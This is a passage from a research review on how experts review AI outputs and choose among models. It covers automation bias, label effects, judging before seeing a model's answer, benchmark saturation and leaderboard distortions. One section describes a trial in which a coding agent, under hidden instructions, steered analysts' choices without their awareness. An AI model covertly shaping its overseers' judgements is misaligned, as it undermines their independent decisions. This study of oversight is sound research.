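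With this product, a missing mark did much more harm than a wrong one. An experiment that planted only wrong marks would have made readers seem quite safe from the product's errors. AuntMinnie does not break down the results by experience, so it is unclear whether senior readers are also less affected by missing marks.

Finally, most of the samples are small, with either too few people, as in the experiment with four experts, or too few errors. Hedman and colleagues tested 259 people but used only three wrong suggestions, so the result may depend as much on the three particular eardrums as on experience. In his review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez treats findings from single studies and simulated reading experiments as reasons for further research rather than as established effects. That seems right for the comparisons between experienced and inexperienced people too.

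### Designs that separate the explanations

To separate skill from resistance, researchers need to know how each group does on the same cases without the AI, and how they measure this affects the results. Hedman and colleagues had people answer all 21 questions alone before starting again with the AI. Küper and colleagues showed the AI's suggestion straight after each answer, beside it. When the AI was wrong, people who had first answered correctly gave up their answer in 54% of cases in the ear experiment, compared with 14% in the skin experiment.

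Part of that gap is probably random. In the ear experiment, when people first answered correctly and the AI agreed, they still gave a wrong answer the second time in 9% of cases. People who are unsure about a photograph don't always judge it the same way twice. In the skin experiment, this happened in only six of 2,853 cases, because the dermatologists could still see what they had just answered. So showing the suggestion immediately gives a cleaner measure of its influence, but it may also make people stick to their first answer.

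A better approach is to prepare three versions of every case, with a right suggestion, a wrong suggestion or none, and randomly give each reviewer one version of each case. Nobody sees a case twice, so reviewers can't remember or reconsider an earlier answer, and hard cases are spread evenly across the versions. The experiment with trainee radiologists already used two of the three versions. If experienced reviewers outperform novices by about as much with wrong suggestions as with none, their advantage is knowledge of the subject. If the gap is larger with wrong suggestions, the AI's mistakes also reduce their accuracy less than they reduce that of novices.

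The researchers should also test each person's skill on a separate set of cases, as in the chest X-ray experiment, and then compare people by skill as well as by years of experience. They should report how people respond to the model's correct suggestions as well as its wrong ones. The errors should come from a real model, include omissions, and range from obvious to subtle. The study should include enough errors that no single case can decide the result.

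## Why experts accept wrong outputs they could have caught

Experts sometimes have the knowledge to catch an error and don't use it. All eight experts in Ma and colleagues' study could presumably read a correlation, but none noticed that the write-up left out that the result was close to zero. More training in statistics would probably not have helped them. Researchers have recently run several experiments on why experts miss errors they could have caught.

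### The label on the output

A reviewer may judge an output partly by where it came from. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a score of five out of ten. The score was either too harsh, for work that deserved an eight, or too lenient, for work that deserved a two. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the score came from an AI system or from a human colleague, and then asked for a final grade.

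In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), the work matched each teacher's subject and came with a checklist showing which parts of the answer were right. The teachers therefore had everything they needed to work out the correct grade.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each final grade was from the correct one. When the score teachers saw was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger on average if they thought the score came from an AI rather than a colleague. A gap of 1 point, for example, would become 1.22 points. When the score was too lenient, the believed source made no statistically detectable difference.

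General trust in AI doesn't explain this. According to Dolan, the teachers had a lower opinion of AI's fairness, competence and accountability than of a colleague's, and most did not want to use it. But when the AI's score was harsh, they rated its ability and responsibility more highly, and those two ratings statistically accounted for over half of the label's effect. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. This explanation may be right, but it is less certain than the 22% difference, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but could not randomly assign the teachers' opinions. A teacher who had already accepted a harsh score might have rated the grader highly to justify it.

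The effect was strongest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those who felt confident with technology. If age is a rough guide to experience, this is weak evidence that experience helps. It also suggests that qualifications and confidence with technology are poor grounds for choosing reviewers.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found that family doctors in Denmark gave an AI's predictions too little weight. They asked 372 doctors to diagnose and treat imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection, then to decide again after seeing either an AI's prediction or the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. The two were equally accurate, but the doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human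 Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise found that radiologists gave a model's predictions too little weight.

The Greek and Danish results are compatible because the two experiments compared AI with different things. The teachers' alternative was a colleague who had apparently made an obvious mistake, while the doctors' alternative was a test they use all the time. The doctors may have distrusted the AI mainly because it was unfamiliar. Both groups responded to the label when they should have considered only the quality of the evidence, but nobody could have predicted from the "AI" label alone which way it would sway them.

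Doctors who did use the AI often misread it, treating its positive and negative results as equally informative when they weren't. Suppose a tool detects 95% of infections but also flags 40% of healthy patients. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises the chance to about 70%, but a negative one lowers it to about 8%. A doctor who gives both results the same weight must be misjudging at least one. When the doctors saw the AI's prediction alongside a second signal that added nothing new, they also counted that signal as extra evidence. The AI led them to prescribe more antibiotics, and Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich attribute the increase to these mistakes.

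### Persuasion without awareness

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that people commonly assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The trial behind that article, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what effect something had.

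The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, a programming agent, studying invented data from a farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised the farms' productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or stop it. Along the way they had to choose between reasonable alternatives, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
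|---|---|---|
| What to measure | yield per unit of operating cost | crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | adjust for differences in their levels | compare their changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | all members | only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | by production | equally |
| What to recommend | stop the service | extend it |

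A random draw determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German article about the trial (Cornelißen, 2026), none of the analysts suspected this.

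On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because the draw was random, it is possible to estimate how many decisions the agent settled. If an analyst would have chosen the same option whatever the agent favoured, the two would still agree half the time by luck. An agreement rate of 86% therefore means that the agent settled about 72% of the decisions, since 72% plus half of the remaining 28% is 86%. (This assumes that nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it.)

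The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less clear. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The earlier choices may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the options that the agent had favoured on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore make the final decision independently but base it on numbers that the agent had largely shaped.

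When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation therefore can't tell from a reviewer's written reasons whether the reviewer thought independently. The analysts may have known that the agent influenced them, since someone who has to justify a statistical method will normally give statistical reasons, whoever suggested them.

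Experts did much the same before language models existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it did students'. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement.

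In the Anthropic trial, analysts may have accepted wrong outputs partly because the agent usually gave its view first. Cornelißen reports that it did so before the analyst had taken a position in about three quarters of the decisions, and that it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a position still switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

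Experience did not reliably reduce the effect. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference either. But the trial provides limited evidence against experience. It included only 50 analysts, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience, and nearly a third of them had worked in analysis for two years or less. They also knew the methods but were new to farming. Someone who had worked with farming cooperatives for years might have had firm views on whether yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost mattered more, and so been harder to persuade.

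Both options were defensible every time, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. Analysts might have resisted more strongly if the agent had argued for something clearly wrong. The 86% therefore measures deference to the agent and is not an estimate of how many errors would get past an expert.

The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who notices that the agent is usually right about code has good reason to listen to it, but being right about code doesn't make its preferences on open questions better than the analyst's own.

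The influence could matter more when many people use the same model. Cornelißen reports that the agent still chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers gave it no side to favour. Ten teams using it might therefore reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation, much as the Danish doctors counted a redundant signal as extra evidence. A reviewer checking the ten analyses for errors would find nothing wrong with any of these choices.

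### Doubt without action

A reviewer can also recognise an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters first scored the videos alone. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own ratings. The instructions included a warning that the AI could be wrong.

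The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The analysis used 26 of these planted errors, all of which raters could check from the video alone. The raters disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with the AI's correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off. They also caught unjustified praise (51%) somewhat more often than unjustified criticism (40%), which fits the Greek teachers' readiness to accept a harsh score.

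These rates show that the raters could tell good scores from bad ones, but not well enough to review a model that is rarely wrong. If they checked 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, they would catch 22 of the errors and raise 95 false alarms, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken.

The raters seldom revised their scores. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But raters who spotted a planted error were usually right to keep their scores, because they had made them before seeing the AI's. Only about 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the right one. That is roughly 11 of 312 ratings.

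The way an organisation arranges the work determines which answer stands when a reviewer does nothing. In the video study, the rater's own score stood unless the rater changed it. When a radiologist opens a finished draft, the draft stands unless the radiologist changes it, so a radiologist who has doubts but does nothing approves the error. People can go against their own correct judgement even without such a default, as did the trainee radiologists who put an image in the right category but still changed the patient's management to fit a wrong AI estimate.

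A reviewer can approve an output with one click, but to overrule the model they have to find the right answer, write it down and perhaps defend it to a colleague. A reviewer who is 60% sure that an output is wrong might reasonably hope that someone else will check it later. None of these experiments measured this extra effort, but an organisation could reduce it by letting reviewers mark an output as doubtful without having to replace it.

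### Losing the option of "I don't know"

That option helps only if reviewers are willing to admit they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model in the experiments would almost always be wrong.

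In the first four experiments, participants with access to AI could choose whether to ask for its answer. In the fifth, the answer appeared automatically. Some participants also won ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI, then with AI | Money at stake: without AI, then with AI |
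|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36%, then 6% | not tested |
| 1b | 44%, then 3% | not tested |
| 2 | 17%, then 1% | 21%, then 2% |
| 3, with reminders of the stakes | 32%, then 2% | 41%, then 8% |
| 4, with AI answers shown automatically | 35%, then 1% | 39%, then 7% |

In experiment 2, participants also rated their confidence. Without money at stake, those with AI were right 10% of the time and those without it 28%, but average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it. Money made participants with AI ask for its answer less often and raised their accuracy to 17%, but they hardly ever declined to answer. Under those rules, answering paid off only if they were more likely to be right than wrong, so most of them should have declined far more often.

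The participants were not professionals reviewing work in their field, and they had little reason to suspect that the AI would be wrong about nearly everything. A radiologist may have a much better sense of what they don't know. Still, the experiments suggest how a reviewer's doubt could disappear before they act on it. Someone who can't interpret an image would ask a colleague if the page were blank, but may feel no need to when it already contains a confident answer.

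The fifth experiment is closest to ordinary review because people saw the advice without asking for it, as reviewers usually do. They declined about as rarely as when they had to ask, so giving reviewers a button to request the model's answer might not do much to preserve their doubt.

### Wrong advice from any source

Doctors trained in AI are still vulnerable to its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received advice without errors, and the other received advice in which the researchers had inserted serious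 errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Like the experiment with trainee radiologists, this one had no group without advice, so part of the difference may come from the second group missing out on help. But about 30% of the doctors didn't consult the model, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

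Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A mistaken referral letter or a senior colleague's wrong diagnosis may mislead a doctor in the same way. The results with estate agents support the objection, since nobody told the agents that a computer had set the price. To show that doctors are especially likely to follow an AI, an experiment would have to give two groups of doctors the same wrong advice, telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a person.

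The Greek trial did this with teachers, and the results fall between the two positions. With lenient scores, the AI's error did no more damage than a colleague's identical error. With harsh scores, it did about a fifth more. Most of the problem would therefore remain even if reviewers treated AI exactly as they treat each other.

Zwaan and colleagues' objection matters for choosing a remedy, because a course on the weaknesses of AI can't fix a general tendency to follow suggestions. But the trial's result is no less important for patients, because a language model can offer a fluent diagnosis for every patient a doctor sees, which no colleague has time to do. Even an ordinary tendency to accept wrong advice could therefore cause many more errors.

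### Judging before seeing the model's answer

The usual remedy is to have reviewers form their own opinion before they see the output. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. The experiments above are consistent with this. The Anthropic analysts had often heard the agent's view before forming their own, while the video raters, who had judged first, rarely moved towards a planted error.

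A newer trial had a less encouraging result. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. In the last block they also mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw. One group had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, and the other saw the answer first.

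The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Judging first did not improve performance. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so the 13-point difference could be partly due to chance. It is therefore better evidence that judging first did little good than that it did harm.

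The same figures show how poorly the physicians adjusted to the AI's reliability. In the last block every suggestion was wrong, so their accuracy of 58% was also their correction rate. In the first block they were less accurate than the AI, at 81% against 90%, and would have done better to accept everything. Their accuracy in that block was

0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.1 × c = 0.81

Since c must be between 0 and 100%, their wrongful override rate was between 10% and 21%. They overruled the AI too often when it was good and too rarely when it was useless. Only six of the 48 said without being asked that the AI had become worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

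The trial was a laboratory test of one skill, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. An AI that goes from 90% to 0% within a session is unlike most real failures. Neely notes that the researchers call their findings initial evidence. But a sudden collapse should be easier to notice than a slow decline, so it isn't reassuring that most of the physicians missed this one.

Judging first may fail because a reviewer's first opinion depends on what they know. Suppose a reviewer working alone would be right about 60% of the cases that the model gets wrong, but abandons a fraction g of those right answers after seeing the model's. The reviewer ends up right in 60% × (1 − g) of these cases, plus any in which they correct their own wrong first answer. Judging first can reduce g, but it can't raise the 60%. If the physicians found heart sounds hard to classify, as many doctors do, they may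 have had few firm first opinions to keep. In the last block, the mismatched cues could also have made their first opinions worse.

Judging first doesn't reduce g to zero either. In the skin, gullet and ear experiments, people answered alone first and still gave up some right answers when the AI was wrong. They did so least often in the skin experiment, where their first answer stayed visible, so reviewers should probably write their answer down and keep it in sight.

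The remedy may also make people ignore good advice, since the dermatologists, who answered first, rarely switched even when the AI was right and they were wrong. A test of any remedy therefore needs to include both right and wrong advice, because a technique that simply made people stubborn would look successful if every suggestion were wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that includes both. It tests a different remedy, a behavioural nudge, on 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician sees six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations are seriously wrong.

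Forming an opinion first also takes time, which is what most organisations hope to save by using a model. A radiologist who had to write a full report before opening the draft would save no time by using it. A hospital could instead ask for a one-line impression of each X-ray, or for full independent readings of a random sample. Software could then compare the radiologist's impression with the draft and send any serious disagreement to a second radiologist. That would catch some errors even when the first radiologist changed their mind after reading the draft, but only if their initial impression was right.

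## Using expert judgement to choose among models

An organisation's choice of model affects how many errors its reviewers face and what kinds. Published test scores can rule out weak models, but they often can't show which of several good ones suits a particular job. Experts usually have to find that out by comparing the models' work on cases like those they handle.

### What published scores leave out

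A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key. It stops helping people choose once the best models all score about the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this saturation and measures it in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, the paper calculates R, the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. Saturation is defined as exp(−R²), which is 1 when the two scores tie and falls towards 0 as R grows. It was 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

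That count depends on the paper's cautious choice to treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which stops a few huge benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 92% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%, R is about 0.5 and saturation is 0.78. With all 10,000 questions counted, R would be about 5 and saturation practically zero. The two-point gap would then be real, but a buyer still couldn't tell whether it mattered for their work.

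Developers often stop reporting scores on older tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no scores for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or MATH-500, a test of mathematics. A buyer comparing one of these models with a smaller rival may find few tests with scores for both.

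A ranking can also depend on how people word their tasks. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had an AI rewrite coding problems to suit an imaginary user, then had an AI judge compare two models' answers from that user's point of view. For an imaginary beginner, one model's win rate rose from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the personalised ones, but only to 6% on neutrally reworded ones. No real beginners took part, so the experiment shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are.

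### Five tools at one hospital

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed 23 managers at a large US hospital from January to November 2019 as they assessed five AI tools. The managers were all radiologists or other medical specialists. They first looked at each tool's AUC, or a similar score for the brain tumour tool. AUC is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms; 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The managers also checked the qualifications of the people who had supplied the correct answers.

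The hospital then tried the tools on its own patients, and all five were disappointing. One manager said the brain tumour tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it."

| Tool | Reported score | Source of the right answers | Problem the managers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Four experts, checked by a neuroradiologist | Experts had several ways of drawing a tumour's edge |
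| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three children's radiologists | Local experts followed different standards |
| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | The study's readers hadn't seen earlier images |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies or one-year follow-up | The tool used two cropped images and no clinical details |
| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | The hospital classed enlarged hearts as normal for this purpose |

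Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is knowledge that people can record as an output, such as the label "malignant" on a mammogram. Know-how is the largely tacit practice by which experts reach a judgement they can rely on, an idea the researchers take from Ryle and Polanyi. A radiologist compares a mammogram with earlier ones, considers the patient's history and may order another scan. The label records none of this, so a score based on labels can't show whether a tool would perform well when the answer depends on know-how.

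A tool doesn't need to work like an expert if its answers are right. But for bone age and brain tumour outlines, no later test could show whether the tool or the expert was right. The managers could compare the tools only with expert opinion, and they found that the experts disagreed with each other and sometimes with themselves.

The study is good evidence that a high score doesn't guarantee agreement with local experts, but weaker evidence that missing know-how caused the disagreement. The developers of the two breast tools checked them against biopsies and follow-up, which was arguably a better standard than the hospital's, in most cases one radiologist's opinion. One manager said the mammogram tool was often wrong, but so was the radiologist. The tools also date from 2019 and worked from much less information than a current model can take in.

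The managers nevertheless continued with three of the five tools. They thought that even a flawed brain tumour tool might improve on their current method. They also thought the chest tool's mistakes were acceptable as long as it didn't miss urgent cases, because a radiologist would still read every image. These decisions required knowledge of the work as well as of the tools' accuracy.

Developers often call an answer key "ground truth". *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* explains that in remote sensing the term has meant measurements made at ground level, as opposed to interpretations of data collected from a distance. An expert's label on a scan is itself an interpretation. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) therefore advises managers to look past performance reports and find out where the answer key came from.

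### Choosing revealing cases

Many people already test models informally, or "vibe-test" them. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, mostly technical people recruited through social media, and 82% had done it. They most often tried tasks from their own work and compared the answers side by side, and some kept favourite test prompts. In the same survey, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), people who build products with language models describe similar habits. One ran the same kind of prompt for different characters in "a gigantic spreadsheet", and another said two or three colleagues would sit down and work through it together.

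A more careful trial starts with a private set of past cases whose right answers have since become clear. Keeping the set private reduces the risk that a model learned the answers in training. A radiologist can recognise hard cases to include even if they can't write a rule for what makes a case hard. They might choose a skin fold that looks like a collapsed lung, an image from the portable machine that leaves a streak, and a scan that looks harmless until someone compares it with last year's.

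People tend to remember dramatic cases and those the last model got wrong, but the next model may fail on different ones. The test set should therefore also include a random sample of ordinary cases. A hospital can estimate a model's error rate only from the random sample, because including the hard cases would exaggerate it. Each model should also receive the information it would have in real use, including any earlier images.

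### Comparing finished work blind

OpenAI used blind comparison on a large scale in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work. The company recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their real work into tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked finished pieces of work without being told whether a model or a person had produced each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

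The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the method is still useful because it lets experts apply standards that nobody has written down. Hiding the source also stops graders from reacting to an "AI" label, as the Greek teachers did. The blinding in GDPval wasn't perfect, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and graders could have recognised other models from their style.

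GDPval doesn't measure how well models do work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, because Patwardhan and colleagues left such tasks out. They also gave the models full instructions. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. An organisation whose staff write short requests should therefore test models on requests like those.

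### Weighing the errors

Experts should record what was wrong with each output as well as which one they preferred. In GDPval, Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, including the layout, fixed some of its problems and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. When other professionals examined the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they most often called it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Someone who knows the job can tell when a misspelt name is trivial and when it could send a drug to the wrong patient.

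The number of errors that remain after review also depends on which kinds the reviewers can correct. Suppose a hospital's radiologists correct 80% of visible mistakes but only 20% of omissions. In 1,000 reports, model A makes 45 visible mistakes and five omissions, and model B makes ten visible mistakes and 20 omissions. B makes fewer errors (30 against 50), but after review it leaves 18 (two visible mistakes and 16 omissions), while A leaves 13 (nine visible mistakes and four omissions). The hospital would probably do better with A, especially if omissions are more dangerous.

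Review time also affects the choice. The GDPval tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, while checking a model's attempt took 109. A professional who checks the model's work and redoes it when it isn't good enough therefore saves time only if more than about 28% of attempts are good enough, allowing a few minutes for the model to run. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that working this way with GPT-5, whose win rate was 39%, would be only 1.12 times as fast as working without a model. The estimate assumes that the professional always recognises bad work, and it leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes.

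### How far to trust experts' preferences

Two experts grading the same GDPval work agreed 71% of the time, while random choices would agree about half the time. If every comparison had one right answer, and each expert independently found it with probability p, they would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². 71% agreement then implies that p is about 82%. The majority view of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, so it is worth asking more than one.

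Real experts may share the same blind spots, and some comparisons have no single right answer. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers need to understand disagreement among experts, not just remove it as noise. If a surgeon prefers short radiology reports and a family doctor prefers detailed ones, a majority vote would hide a good reason to give them different models or instructions.

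Experts generally seem to agree with each other more than lay people do. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support messages on three qualities. Their agreement was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between pairs of lay raters was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, though on a slightly different statistic. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed this way. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers' ratings of summaries didn't track experts' ratings on any of four criteria. Agreement doesn't prove that the experts were right, but an organisation choosing a model for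 specialists has little reason to rely on a crowd's preferences.

An AI judge is cheaper than an expert and sometimes agrees with experts nearly as often as experts agree with each other. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, but it was built on GPT-5 and did less well on work by OpenAI's more capable models. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), another AI judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%.

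Length and style can sway experts as well. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 blind preferences from 357 clinicians, who asked their own questions and chose between two models' answers. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, and answers with more bold text and lists were also more likely to win. Adjusting for style changed the ratings little overall (the correlation was 0.96), although the top model fell to third. Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their preferences, citing depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in about a fifth. They may have cited accuracy less often because both answers were often accurate, rather than because they cared less about it.

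It is hard to know how much of this is bias. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from a French government website where people compare models. Answers with more bold text, by a typical margin, had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 53%. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But the adjusted ranking didn't match other tests of ability any better, perhaps because a clear layout is part of a good answer. A hospital could give all its candidate models the same instructions about length and format, so that its experts' choices depend more on other differences between the answers.

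### Public leaderboards

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known ranking based on votes. Visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has annualised revenue of $100 million.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena had let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This practice inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 equal versions and a standard error of 5 points on each score, the highest would be about 10 points too high on average. Training on Arena data also raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made of similar prompts. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked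 at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their evidence ends in April 2025, and Arena's rules may have changed since.

Small distortions matter because the leading models have such similar scores. IT之家 reported in September 2026 that the top ten on Arena's main ranking all scored between 1,492 and 1,507. On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a gap of 15 means that people would prefer the first model to the tenth in about 52% of decisive votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed that removing 0.003% of the votes in an earlier set of Arena data could change which model came first. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so losing the same number at random would rarely have that effect. Still, a hospital should treat the top ten as candidates for its own trial and pay little attention to their order.

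### How many comparisons a trial needs

Suppose experts prefer one model's work in a share p of comparisons, ignoring ties. The number of comparisons needed to distinguish p from an even split is approximately

n = [0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

This gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. It also limits the chance of finding a difference between equally good models to 5%.

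| True preference for the better model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52.2% (a 15-point gap on Arena) | about 4,200 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 80% | about 20 |

At GDPval's pace of at least an hour per comparison, 47 comparisons would take one expert more than a week, and 780 would take about 20 weeks. A few days of trying out two models might produce 20 comparisons. If the better model's true win rate were 55%, the worse model would win more of those 20 about a quarter of the time, and the trial would show a statistically significant preference for the better one only about 6% of the time.

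A small trial can reveal a large difference between models. In *DSArena* (2026), people compared data-science reports written by AI agents, and Claude Opus 5 won 324 of its 366 comparisons (88.5%). About a dozen comparisons would usually be enough to detect a preference that strong. If a trial of 50 cases finds no clear winner, a hospital can reasonably choose on price, speed or how easy the errors are to catch, but the result doesn't show that the models are equally good.

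These numbers hold only if the comparisons are independent. Ten experts judging the same five cases provide less information than 50 different cases would, and one expert judging 50 cases mainly reveals that expert's taste. Comparing more models also takes more work. Wu and colleagues offer clinicians a personal ranking after 20 votes, but their 12 models form 66 possible pairs, so most pairs would have no votes. A preference trial can also easily miss a rare but dangerous fault. If 1% of a model's outputs contain such a fault, there is a 62% chance that none will appear in 47 cases.

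Impressions formed months apart are even less reliable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that hadn't changed. For 14 pairs of models that people judged often in both years, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The same voters became harsher over time, probably because better models had raised their expectations. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level.

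A radiologist who rated one model "good" in spring and another "fair" in autumn may have changed standards in between. When a new version arrives, the hospital should run the old and new models on the same cases and have its experts compare the results side by side. If the old model is no longer available, the experts can use its saved outputs.

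## Rare errors, growing volume and attention

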